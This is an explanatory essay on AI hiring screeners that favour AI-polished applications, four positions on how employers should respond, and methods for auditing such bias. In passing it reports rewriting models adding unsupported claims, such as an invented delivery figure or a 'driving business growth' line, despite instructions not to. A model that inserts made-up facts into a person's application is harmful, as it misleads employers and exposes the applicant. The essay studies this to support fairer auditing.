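# AI screeners, polished applications and people without AI writing tools

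## How AI screeners read written applications

An AI screener is a language model that scores, ranks or filters written applications before a human reads them, or instead of a human. Most of the evidence about screeners comes from hiring, though some universities, research funders and lenders use language models in similar ways. Applicants can use language models too. A job seeker can paste a rough CV into ChatGPT and get a fluent one back in seconds, so some of the text screeners receive has been written or improved by a language model.

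In some tests, AI screeners have scored text from a language model higher than a person's own account of the same career. If this also happens in real hiring, people without AI writing tools lose places for a reason unrelated to how well they would do the job. How much they lose depends a good deal on what the screener receives, what it returns, and how the employer uses the result.

### What goes in and what comes out

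Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns on surveillance and data, set up two commercial screeners, Manatal and Talenteria, on free trials in early 2026. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the screening process. The employer pastes a job description into a text box and can add criteria, such as a language requirement. The applicant uploads a CV. The platform then shows the employer a match score and a short written summary of how the applicant fits the role.

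After an application is uploaded, the model scores it by following an instruction, called a prompt, which can be very simple. College Recruiter's *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers* (2026), a job board's opinion piece, describes a prompt that tells the model to read the résumé, compare it with the job posting and return a score from 1 to 100. College Recruiter believes almost all the new hiring tools are thin layers over general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If this opinion is even roughly right, the model that scores an application will often be one that applicants also use to write theirs.

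The model receives the application as a single text that combines content and polish. Content is the facts the application states, such as skills, experience, results and plans. Polish is the wording, fluency, tone and layout, which can change while the facts stay the same. A simple prompt of this kind contains no instruction to score the content and disregard the polish.

The employer, or the vendor, also chooses what form the judgment takes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six.

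| Form of judgment | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Binary | Shortlist or reject |
| Ordinal | A category from 1 to 5 |
| Scalar | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | For each qualification: present, absent or unclear |
| Pairwise | The stronger of two applications, or a tie |
| Listwise | A ranking of several applications (four in this experiment) |

Roy and colleagues used a language model to write 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing known qualifications, and had four open-weight models score them. For a backend software engineering job, one of the models, MiniMax-M3, gave the baseline résumé an average of 72.0 points. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three that were preferred but not required. Each required qualification was therefore worth about four points, and each preferred one about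 three. For this model and job, a four-point bonus for smooth prose would count about as much as a required qualification.

When the researchers had the same model make a shortlist-or-reject decision, it shortlisted every one of those versions every time. A yes-or-no screener may therefore ignore polish, but possibly for the same reason that it ignores a missing skill. With a rubric, which seems the natural way to tie a model's judgment to facts, all four models reliably detected added qualifications. They were much less reliable at detecting that a required qualification had been removed, with detection rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

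When an AI screener compares two résumés, their order can affect which one it picks. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first.

### From score to shortlist

A shortlist is the group of applicants who go forward, usually to an interview. An employer can build one from scores by passing everyone above a threshold, or by ranking the applicants and taking as many from the top as it has interview slots. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the first method in its guide *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). According to the guide, a high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below the threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter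 has looked at the application.

Some employers keep a person in the screening process, but this does not always change much. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees applicants sorted into green, amber and red. The manager concentrates on the green group, reviews some of the amber, and glances at the red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager submits them.

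Score thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" decisions from its "reject" decisions. It was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two, so an application scoring 65 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others.

A few extra points increase an applicant's chance of passing by a larger proportion when fewer applicants pass. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, that polish adds two points, and that few applicants get this lift. For an applicant about whom nothing else is known, polish raises the chance of passing from 50% to 58% if half of all applicants pass, from 10% to 14% if one in ten passes, and from 1% to about 1.7% if one in a hundred passes. The relative gain is about a sixth in the first case and two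 thirds in the last. If everyone else polishes and the employer still takes the same number, the passing score rises by two points, and the chance for an applicant without a tool drops from 10% to about 7%, or from 1% to about 0.6%. These figures are calculated from the assumptions above, not taken from a test.

Real applicant numbers vary widely by source. Workday, which sells hiring software, put the median at 69 applicants per filled role in October 2026, up from 58 a year earlier, according to *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks. HR Dive reported that Employ, another software firm, counted an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025. A third firm, iCIMS, gives an average of only 31, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*.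 A few vacancies with thousands of applicants will pull an average far above a median, and the firms presumably serve different kinds of employer, so none of these numbers represents hiring in general.

Early-career jobs are more crowded, at least in Britain, where HireVue's *Global Early Careers Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports 140 applications per vacancy, against 42 in Australia. The ICO's *Key findings* mentions one company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, which matches the one-in-a-hundred case above, although that company sifted people with a personality assessment instead of reading CVs.

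Scores also vary when the applications are identical. In Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, ten identical CVs for ten identical legal jobs received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 on Talenteria. The testers later set the rejection threshold at 6, which would have rejected two of the ten. Talenteria replied that it has since moved to a newer OpenAI model and changed its scoring, so its current product may behave differently. A difference of 1.73 points could easily outweigh a small bonus for good prose in any single application. But random variation affects everyone alike and tends to even out for a person who applies for forty jobs, whereas a bonus for polish favours the same people each time.

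### Two applicants with the same record

Paula and Nell, two invented applicants, both want a job as a transport coordinator. Each has spent four years in a depot office, planning routes for twelve vans and dealing with late deliveries. They have used the same stock-control software, and their references are equally good. Paula pays monthly for an AI writing tool, while Nell has none and writes her own application.

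Nell writes, "I did the rota for 12 vans and sorted things out when drops were late." Paula starts with much the same sentence, and her AI tool changes it to "Scheduled a fleet of 12 vans and resolved late deliveries." Both sentences report the same work, so the change is polish in the strict sense. If a screener scores Paula higher because of it, the higher score isn't based on any additional information about her.

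Paula's tool could also help in a more useful way, by comparing her draft with the advert and asking whether she has experience of the stock-control software the employer wants. She does, but had forgotten to mention it. Nell has the same experience and also forgot to mention it, but nobody asks her. Their applications now differ in content even though their careers are the same. It is hard to fault the screener for giving Paula more points, since it can only assess what is on the page. Nell still loses out because she had no help. Teaching the screener to ignore style would not change that, but an application form that asked everyone about stock-control software would.

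Or the tool might make up a figure and write that Paula "cut late deliveries by 30%". *Even professional CV writers are warning not to use AI* (Hale, 2026) lists exaggerated skills and inaccurate information among the signs of an AI-written résumé. An employer that wants to stop this needs to check facts, and few people would defend the practice.

The dispute over AI screeners is mainly about the first of these, polish on its own. In the plain case, Paula's tool changes only the wording, but real rewrites are seldom that limited. "Scheduled" and "did the rota for" are close enough in meaning, but "led fleet operations" would imply authority that Paula never had, and a tool can introduce that kind of change without her noticing. Rewriting can also lose facts. The CVs that ChatGPT produced for Privacy International left out the names of companies and universities that the human-written versions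 had given, and one had a bracketed placeholder where the degree should have been. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of polish has to check first that the facts stayed the same.

### Two kinds of preference

A screener "prefers" a text only in the sense that it tends to score that text higher. It may prefer AI-written text from any model. It may also show self-preference, a tendency to score its own output higher than text by a person or another model.

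The difference hardly matters to Nell, who loses either way, but it matters quite a lot to Paula. If the screener favors AI text in general, any decent tool will help her. Under self-preference, she gains most when her tool happens to run on the same model as the employer's screener, which she has no way of knowing, and a paying user of the wrong product might do little better than Nell. An employer could offset self-preference by adding a second screener built on another model, but that wouldn't help against a preference that all the models share.

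To tell whether a screener favors its own model's writing or polished writing from any model, a test needs several models to rewrite the same applications and several to score them. Privacy International's trial was not designed to do this. Its ChatGPT CVs outscored the human-written ones on both platforms, and Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's models in initial screening, so self-preference is possible there. But the testers had also given ChatGPT the entire job listing, and they suggest that keyword matching may explain the higher scores.

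### How common both uses are

Good figures on applicants' use of AI are scarce, and they vary. In March and April 2026, Zogby Analytics polled more than 1,500 US adults who had jobs or were looking for one. Employ sponsored the poll and published the results in its *2026 Job Seeker Nation Report*. Only 28% said they use AI to help with their job search, down three percentage points from the year before. Of those, 47% use it to write or review résumés and 38% to draft cover letters, or about 13% and 11% of everyone polled.

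Workday's October report puts the share of job seekers using AI tools in their search far higher, at 84%, according to Past the Bots, which does not give the sample. This may be partly because only 35% of Employ's respondents were actively looking for a job. Both figures also include uses such as finding vacancies, which don't affect the application itself. Employ's breakdown is more useful here, and it suggests that many other people are in Nell's position.

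The figure in the title of O'Bannon (2026), *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, could include employers that only use AI to draft job adverts. Privacy International cites an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated or algorithmic system to prioritise, rank or deselect candidates, which would include older keyword filters. Neither figure is the share of employers that have a language model score written applications.

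Stronger evidence shows that employers use AI to screen written applications, but gives less detail on how widely they do so. Greenhouse, which also sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that employers increasingly use AI to filter applications. Carter (2026), writing for the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO found employers using automated tools to score and rank people from CVs and written applications, typically early on and before any direct contact with a human. It also found that they used the tools only for particular kinds of recruitment, mostly for roles that draw many applicants and for graduate or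 early-career jobs.

The British jobs site CV-Library found that job seekers are changing their CVs because they believe AI may read them instead of a person, as Jones (2026) reported in *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*. CV-Library worried that competing to beat the software could make it harder for anyone to stand out.

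## Four views on what a screener should do with polish

If a screener scores Paula above Nell for the same four years in a depot office, the employer could respond in four ways. It could make the screener disregard the wording, or make sure that Nell gets a writing tool too. It could decide that good wording deserves the extra points. Or it could stop scoring documents that people write at home with whatever help they can find. Each response has serious defenders. Many of them work or study at universities, which have been setting rules on AI in applications since 2023. Many also have a human reader in mind, so their reasons do not always apply to an AI screener.

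### Ignore the polish

An employer wants to know who can do the job, and a language model's rewrite of a résumé adds no information about that. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a mathematical model of hiring. The paper divides a résumé into fundamental features and style features, roughly content and polish. In its hiring model, a language model that rewrites the résumé keeps the fundamental features and replaces the style features with its own, so the style the employer sees depends only on the tool.

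Cohen and colleagues also assume that two groups of applicants have the same spread of qualifications but one has access to a better language model. Any gap in the groups' results must then come from the tools. The researchers worry that companies may be selecting the people who used the best models instead of the best-qualified people. Someone who thinks that good writers make better employees could still accept the assumption of equal qualifications, since it only means that good writers are equally common in both groups.

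Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) reach a similar position in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, based on experiments on self-preference in résumé screening. They write that this bias "rewards access to specific generative technologies" and penalises equally qualified people who lack it. They think employers also lose by passing over strong candidates who didn't use the "right" tool and advancing weaker ones who did. They add that the dominant model's style could become entrenched among applicants over many rounds of hiring. They want organisations to disclose whether they screen résumés with AI and what safeguards they have, and outside auditors to measure self-preference as well as demographic bias.

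In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) call the price of access to a leading model a "gate tax". They tested models on product adverts, paper abstracts and film summaries, not job applications, but the argument fits Paula and Nell well. Nell loses because she will not or cannot pay, and Paula also has a complaint if she pays every month only to avoid being marked down.

None of these researchers proposes a screener that completely ignores polish. Xu and colleagues try simpler fixes, such as telling the screener to judge only the quality of the content. Cohen and colleagues assume that an employer has bought its scoring software and cannot change how it works, so they have the employer run every résumé through a language model. This gives polish to everyone who lacks it, which is close to what defenders of AI writing tools want.

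### Give everyone the tools

Applicants had help long before ChatGPT. Education Week (2024) reported that nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a private admissions consultant. Others have a parent or teacher who will read a draft for free. In *Advice for college applicants*, Woolley (2025), who heads undergraduate admission at Georgia Tech, points out that some students have nobody like that. He calls AI "a great substitute" for such a person, provided that the student doesn't leave the work to it. On this view, a ban on AI would take away the cheapest form of help and leave the expensive ones.

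Arizona State University's law school made much the same argument in 2023, when it allowed applicants to use generative AI. The University of Michigan Law School had announced a ban the week before (TaxProf Blog, *Unlike Michigan, Arizona State Allows Use Of ChatGPT On Law School Applications*, 2023). In its announcement, ASU Law described generative AI as available to nearly everyone, "regardless of their economic situation". Its dean, Stacy Leeds, wanted to "level the playing field" and noted that some applicants hire consultants (Hupka, *ASU's law school to let prospective students use AI on applications*).

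There is also an economic case that doesn't depend on fairness. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a "clarity view". On this view, a better-written résumé makes it easier for an employer to understand facts that were true all along, so help with writing benefits both sides. In a 2021 experiment on an online labour market, the researchers gave a random half of new jobseekers a tool that suggested corrections to their profiles. Those with the tool were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied. If that holds generally, an employer has little reason to strip polish out, and would do better to polish Nell's CV as well.

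This is a good argument about human readers. A busy recruiter might not work out what Nell meant by "sorted things out when drops were late". A language model probably understands the phrase, and if it does, clarity cannot be why it scores Paula higher. The 2021 tool also corrected what people had written, whereas current tools can write the whole text.

Allowing a tool is different from providing one. The law school in Arizona only gave permission. The labour market in the 2021 experiment built the help into the box where people typed their profiles, so nobody in the treated group had to find or pay for it. Freelancer.com, another online labour market, launched a tool that writes cover letters in April 2023 but restricted it to members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026).

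Anderson (2026), in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, doubts that access alone would be enough. Anderson teaches writing to low-income college applicants whose parents did not go to college, and finds that they often learn to use AI without guidance. One sent in essay drafts that sounded as if Claude had written them. Anderson argues that not using AI could be a competitive disadvantage where a college allows it. Allowing AI without helping applicants use it could therefore widen the gap that Leeds hoped to narrow.

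### Let the writing count

Some people want readers to keep giving credit for good writing because it may reflect a person's ability and communication skills. Van Inwegen and colleagues reject this position but describe it fairly, calling it the "signaling view". If good writing does reflect these things, a tool that improves everyone's prose hides important information and leads to poor hiring decisions. The argument is strongest where writing is a large part of the work. A press officer who can't write a clear paragraph is bad at the job, and a history student who can't will struggle with the course. The argument is weaker for a transport coordinator, but it still has some force.

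Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held this view for a while. In early 2025 it asked job applicants not to use AI in their applications (Fortune, 2025), saying it wanted to evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills" (quoted in Xataka On's *Anthropic Adds a Warning to Its Job Applications*). By July it had changed the rule. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it. The company now says it wants people who excel at collaborating with AI, so a polished application can still count as evidence of skill, but the skill is working with AI. It also says that it does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

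Universities that care about applicants' own writing set different limits on AI use. Caltech warns that applicants can lose a place by relying on AI to outline or draft an essay, or by letting it replace their own voice and tone. It accepts the kind of spelling and grammar check that a teacher might do, according to Shimabukuro (2026). The University of Pennsylvania does not prohibit AI but asks applicants to retain ownership of their work, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Admissions releases AI guidelines for undergraduate application cycle* (2026). The Common App, the form that many American colleges share, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Anderson asks readers to imagine attending a school where no one has taught them how to use AI ethically, and applying to five colleges with five different policies.

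Students have defended the essay for another reason. Kawa (2026), in *We are losing the student voice in college applications*, argues that grades show how well applicants perform and activity lists show what they have done, but neither shows who they are. A column in The Cavalier Daily (2025), the University of Virginia's student newspaper, urged the university to restore its supplemental essays, partly to preserve personal expression. Someone who reads essays to hear an individual voice should be unhappy with a screener that prefers a language model's prose.

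At least one university, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, has used AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. It faced heavy criticism when its student newspaper reported this in January 2025. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it to*, adds that the university then updated its website to say that AI provides "data points" and that trained people evaluate every application. The university declined to comment to Gecker.

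Judging applicants on their writing makes sense only if they wrote it themselves. A ban on AI writing tools cannot guarantee that when people write at home, and it gives those who break it an advantage over those who obey it.

### Stop ranking people on unsupervised text

An institution that cannot know who wrote a text can ask for something else. Singapore Management University did so in 2024, when it abolished the essay in which undergraduate applicants explained their values, approach to learning and achievements outside class. Its provost, Timothy Clark, said the reforms would push students away from using generative AI in admissions statements, according to Times Higher Education's *Personal statements scrapped over growing ChatGPT use* (2024).

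Caltech applicants who submit a research project upload it to an AI chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty review the recording. The admissions director, Ashley Pallie, told Gecker that the interview is meant to show whether applicants can "claim this research intellectually". It tests whether they understand the project, however well written the report is. Anthropic asks applicants not to use AI in live interviews or take-home assessments unless it says otherwise. Take-home assessments are unsupervised, so there the rule relies on applicants' honesty.

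Princeton asks for a graded school paper, according to GradPilot's *UCAS Kills the Personal Statement. Will American Colleges Follow?*. A teacher has seen and marked that work, though the student may still have had help with it. UCAS, Britain's shared university admissions service, has replaced its free-form personal statement with several shorter questions. GradPilot argues that specific questions are harder to fake because a model cannot invent the particular facts. But an applicant can give the model those facts, and applicants still write their answers unsupervised.

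Several American universities have cut application essays recently, but not all of them have rejected unsupervised writing. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026) reports the end of a 350-word essay. Georgia Tech followed the University of Georgia in dropping its additional essays, but said it wanted to simplify the process, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026). The University of Virginia dropped its supplemental essays too, but its applicants still send a personal statement, so it still relies on some unsupervised text.

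Honors colleges and scholarship programmes frequently require essays even when the university does not, according to The College Investor. This matters to poorer students, because an applicant without help may still have to write an essay to apply for funding.

Other kinds of evidence have their own biases. After Freelancer.com introduced its cover-letter tool, employers gave more weight to workers' past records on the site, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. A check of past records would suit Nell but do much less for a school leaver. Anderson notes that in university admissions, test scores correlate with household income, and advanced courses are easier to find in well-funded school districts.

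Interviewing every applicant would also take a lot of time. Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications in one year for a class of 7,000. A ten-minute interview with each applicant would take about 9,600 hours, not counting the time to write notes. An institution could use an AI interviewer, as Caltech does for research projects, or interview only a shortlist. But it would need some way to make the shortlist, which is what many employers already use a screener for.

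### The questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about what an application is for. People who see it as a way to collect facts will mind help with the wording much less than people who see it as a sample of the applicant's own work. Evidence is unlikely to settle that difference. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on five questions.

1. Does a screener still prefer polished text when the content is equal? If it does not, a screener that ignores polish would change little.

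2. Who lacks the tools? ASU Law thought in 2023 that nearly everyone had access, while Cohen and colleagues assume that a privileged group has better models. If the real gap is in skill and guidance, as Anderson believes, free subscriptions will not close it.

3. Does polish predict merit? It may have done so when people wrote for themselves and have stopped doing so since. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of AI use by job candidates and entrepreneurs, the effect on screening depends on how the gain from AI relates to expertise. If weaker candidates gain more, the difference between good and bad applications shrinks.

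4. What does the law require? Lacking an AI tool is not in itself a ground for a discrimination claim. Disparate-impact law deals with neutral practices that fall harder on a legally protected group, whatever the intent, so a claim would have to connect the missing tool to something like race, age or disability.

5. Can anyone remove the preference without making the screener less accurate? A model that learns to disregard wording might also miss the difference between "scheduled" and "led". If removal costs little accuracy, an employer could do it without waiting for everyone to get a tool. If it costs a lot, providing tools or asking for other evidence becomes more attractive.

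## How to test whether a screener favours AI-polished text

The simplest way to find out whether a screener favours polish is to give it the same application twice, once in plain wording and once polished, and see whether the result changes. This is a paired test. Both versions describe one person, so the applicant's ability cannot explain a difference between them. An employer, a vendor or a researcher could run the test in five steps:

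1. Collect applications that people wrote without AI.
2. Have an AI tool polish each one.
3. Check that the polished version neither adds nor loses a fact, and repair or discard the pairs that fail.
4. Have the screener judge both versions, with the settings it uses on real applicants.
5. Count how often the result changes, and in which direction.

A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a preference that the screener doesn't have, or hide one that it does.

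### Making two versions with the same facts

Xu and colleagues started from 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had put on LiveCareer.com before language models were widely used. Recent applications would look more like what employers now receive, but some would already contain AI text, so the test would partly compare AI-polished applications with each other. However, the screening model may have seen old public résumés in training, and Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that this can distort a test. A tester with a budget could pay people to write new applications under supervision.

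The polishing step is difficult because the model can change the facts on the page as well as the wording. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest of the document. The screener then saw only the two summaries, which gave different facts about the same candidate. One person's own summary mentions customer service and network problems. GPT-4o's replacement adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and jobs as a teacher and nursing aide, so anyone might prefer it for its content.

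Xu and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to testing polish alone. They told each model to improve the existing summary without adding skills, roles or achievements and without removing anything. But the smallest model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, still added a claim to one person's summary, "driving business growth", that was not in the original.

Instructions are therefore not enough, and a person or a program has to check the result. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used a program that rejected a version if it lacked a required fact or added an unsupported skill. It passed 505 of 510 versions. This worked because the applicants were invented and came with a list of facts. With real résumés, the tester has to draw up that list or read each pair of versions. Castleman and colleagues read a sample of 80 pairs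 and threw out four with small errors. Some reading is probably unavoidable, because an inflated claim such as "led fleet operations" would pass a check for employer, dates and number of vans.

AI-polished versions also tend to be longer, and a screener may favour longer text. Xu and colleagues asked for summaries of 30 to 80 words, a range that covers roughly the middle half of the human-written summaries by length. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, asked for cover letters of 350 to 400 words and got averages from 288 to 370, depending on the model. Because models can miss the requested length, a tester should also measure the length of the text they produce.

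Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write letters for the same candidates and nine models score them, which makes it possible to distinguish a model's preference for its own writing from a general preference for AI text. But people wrote none of the letters, so the study cannot show what an applicant without AI loses. To measure that loss, the tester has to include letters that applicants wrote without AI.

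### Rewriting both versions

A language model asked to change one thing in a text usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, using film reviews and a model that scores text. They put typos into the reviews that began with a vowel and left the others clean. Then they asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos. Comparing the originals with the rewrites therefore suggested that the scoring model gave reviews lower scores for opening with a vowel, when the typos were lowering the scores.

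Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The tool rewrites a review so that it no longer starts with a vowel, then rewrites the result so that it does, and the tester compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos any more. The measured effect of an opening vowel stayed close to zero, as it should, however many typos the researchers had added. For a plain application, the same method gives:

Effect of polish = average of [score of the polished rewrite − score of that rewrite turned back into plain wording]

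*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tests whether screeners favour candidates who express trust in AI. As a related control, it uses a language model to write both the trusting and the sceptical versions in the same professional tone.

Whether an audit of polish should use a double rewrite depends on what the tester wants to know. A double rewrite would leave out some of Paula's advantage, because corrected typos are part of what she gets from her tool. It would also miss a preference for AI text as such, because an AI tool wrote both versions. It is the better design for isolating one feature, such as a confident tone, but the side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. A tool told to write plainly may not tidy the grammar as thoroughly as one told to polish.

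A cautious tester could score Nell's original, the polished version, and the polished version turned back into plain wording. The difference in score between the original and the plain rewrite would roughly measure the effect of rewriting by itself.

### Scores or head-to-head choices

The screener can score each version separately, or it can compare both and pick one. Comparing them tends to bring out a preference for style. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparison strengthens models' preference for long text and an authoritative tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added a distracting feature to one of two responses and found that this changed the models' choices between the two far more often than it changed separate scores.

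Some of those verdicts mean very little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When asked to choose between the answers, the model still picked winners, and on many questions its choice changed when it was asked again.

Separate scores have the opposite fault and can hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a model scoring answers out of 100 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same question identical scores 67% of the time. The researchers asked GPT-5 to choose between the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one was better by their reference standard, and it picked the better one 78.5% of the time.

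The test should assess CVs the same way the employer's screener does. If the screener scores each CV separately against a threshold, a preference for AI-polished text that appears only when CVs are compared head-to-head won't cause any applicant to be rejected. If the screener ranks applicants against each other, a test that scores each CV separately could miss that preference.

A head-to-head test should also run every pair in both orders, because Roy and colleagues found a bias towards the second résumé. Xu and colleagues put the two texts in random order, which evens out this bias across a large sample, but the order can still decide the result for any single pair. The test should let the screener call a tie, too.

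Because scores vary from one run to the next, each version should be scored several times. Pagan and colleagues used four runs, and Roy and colleagues used 20. Pagan and colleagues also measured how much the ranking changes when all candidates use the same tool. They ranked 50 candidates by CV alone, added cover letters, and counted how many of the top 25 lost their place to someone from the bottom 25. When one model had written all the letters, between 7.6% and 9.5% of the top group dropped out. The researchers subtracted this baseline to estimate the effect of using different tools. The largest remaining effect, for the worst combination of tools, was 7.3 percentage points, or about two candidates in 25, which is roughly half what it would have been without the subtraction.

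### Counting the changes

Suppose an employer scores 400 applications in both versions and passes everyone above its threshold. The results of this invented test are as follows.

| | Polished version passes | Polished version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version passes** | 100 | 20 |
| **Plain version fails** | 60 | 220 |

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change, in either direction, when only the presentation changes. Here 60 of the 400 applicants pass only with the polished version and 20 pass only with the plain one, so the flip rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. The net advantage of polish is 60 minus 20, or 40 applicants, which raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%.

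If the numbers had been 40 and 40, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the net advantage would be zero. That screener would be unreliable, and some applicants would have good reason to complain, but owning a writing tool wouldn't help applicants on average.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the net advantage. It uses only the applicants whose result changed. If polish made no difference on average, about as many of them should gain from it as lose by it. With *b* for those who pass only when polished and *c* for those who pass only when plain:

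McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 20 or more less than once in 100,000. The number of applicants matters a great deal. With 40 applicants and the same proportions, six would pass only with the polished version and two only with the plain one. The statistic would then be 2, too low for the employer to rule out chance.

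A small effect can produce a large test statistic, so the tester should report the net advantage with its margin of error. In this example, the 95% range is about 6 to 14 points.

Random variation between runs inflates the flip rate much more than it distorts the net advantage. The employer can measure this variation by scoring the plain versions twice. If 40 of the 400 decisions change, much of the 20% flip rate is noise. But noise should help about as many applicants as it hurts, so it would not normally create a 10-point advantage for polish.

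### When one version is better written

A polished application may be easier to understand as well as smoother, and some people would not call it bias if a screener rewarded that. Xu and colleagues therefore define two measures. They call the simpler one statistical parity bias. It is the raw gap in selection rates:

Raw gap = P(chosen | the screener's model wrote it) − P(chosen | a person wrote it)

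P stands for probability, and the condition follows the vertical bar. When the screener must pick one text from each pair, the two probabilities add up to 100%. A screener that picks its own model's text in 90 of 100 pairs has a raw gap of 80 points.

The other measure, equal opportunity bias, counts only the choices in which the text was the better of its pair:

Equal-quality gap = P(chosen | the model wrote it and it is better) − P(chosen | a person wrote it and it is better)

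In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, human judges prefer the model's version in 60 and the person's in 40. The screener agrees with the judges on 57 of the 60 (95%) but only 20 of the 40 (50%), so the equal-quality gap is 45 points. Overall, the screener picks the model's text 77 times and the person's 23 times, a raw gap of 54 points. Better writing explains some of the raw gap in this example, but less than half.

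Xu and colleagues define quality as clarity, coherence, fluency and organisation, which is very nearly what polish means. The raw gap is therefore the closer measure of what Nell loses, provided that the applications being compared contain the same facts. The equal-quality gap is what remains after setting aside the screener's preference for good writing. The raw gap is more relevant to people who want screeners to ignore polish, while those who think writing should count will care more about the equal-quality gap.

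Nobody can observe quality directly, so Xu and colleagues hold it equal in two ways. One is a regression, a statistical model that predicts which text the screener picks. It includes a term for who wrote the text, along with measures of style, such as word count, long words, tone and pronouns, and measures of how far the summary overlaps with the rest of the résumé. If β is the coefficient for the screener's own text, the gap is:

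Equal-quality gap = e^β ÷ (1 + e^β) − 1 ÷ (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, so the model would pick its own text about 91% of the time and the alternative about 9%. The "82%" bias is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

The regression can adjust only for measured features. It may also adjust too much, because tone and long words are part of polish. It works best when the screener's choices vary. The regression for GPT-4o has a pseudo-R² of 0.915, where 1 is a perfect prediction, so there were few surprising choices to help separate the effect of authorship from the effect of style. The estimate compares two texts with identical style measures, so it relies on extrapolation if such pairs are rare.

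The alternative to choosing style measures is to ask people to compare the texts. Xu and colleagues hired 18 raters through Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Each rater compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each text. This method relies on the raters' taste, and these raters had less than two minutes per pair and were not chosen for being recruiters.

The samples were also small, with three raters and 90 judgements per comparison. For one comparison between two models, Xu and colleagues report a 95% interval only one point wide, from 12.4 to 13.4. With 90 judgements, I would expect a margin of roughly ten points or more on either side.

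Other researchers avoid human judgement by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models favour their own answers partly because those answers are right. A résumé has no answer key, but one control from this research would carry over. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues took questions that the judging model had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and the judging model often voted for that too. On average, this tendency to vote for wrong answers whichever model wrote them accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

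In a résumé audit, the tester could polish Nell's text with the screener's own model and with a rival model, then keep only the pairs of rewrites that human judges rate equally. If the screener prefers both rewrites to Nell's original by the same margin, it favours polish in general rather than its own model's writing, but Nell would still be at a disadvantage.

### Stable decisions and correct ones

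Chen and Xiao's September 2026 study shows why a flip rate must be interpreted carefully. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using O\*NET, an American database of jobs and the skills they require. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline and two underqualified. Every candidate's résumé came in five versions: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI polish, and one with the kind of layout damage that occurs when software extracts text from a file.

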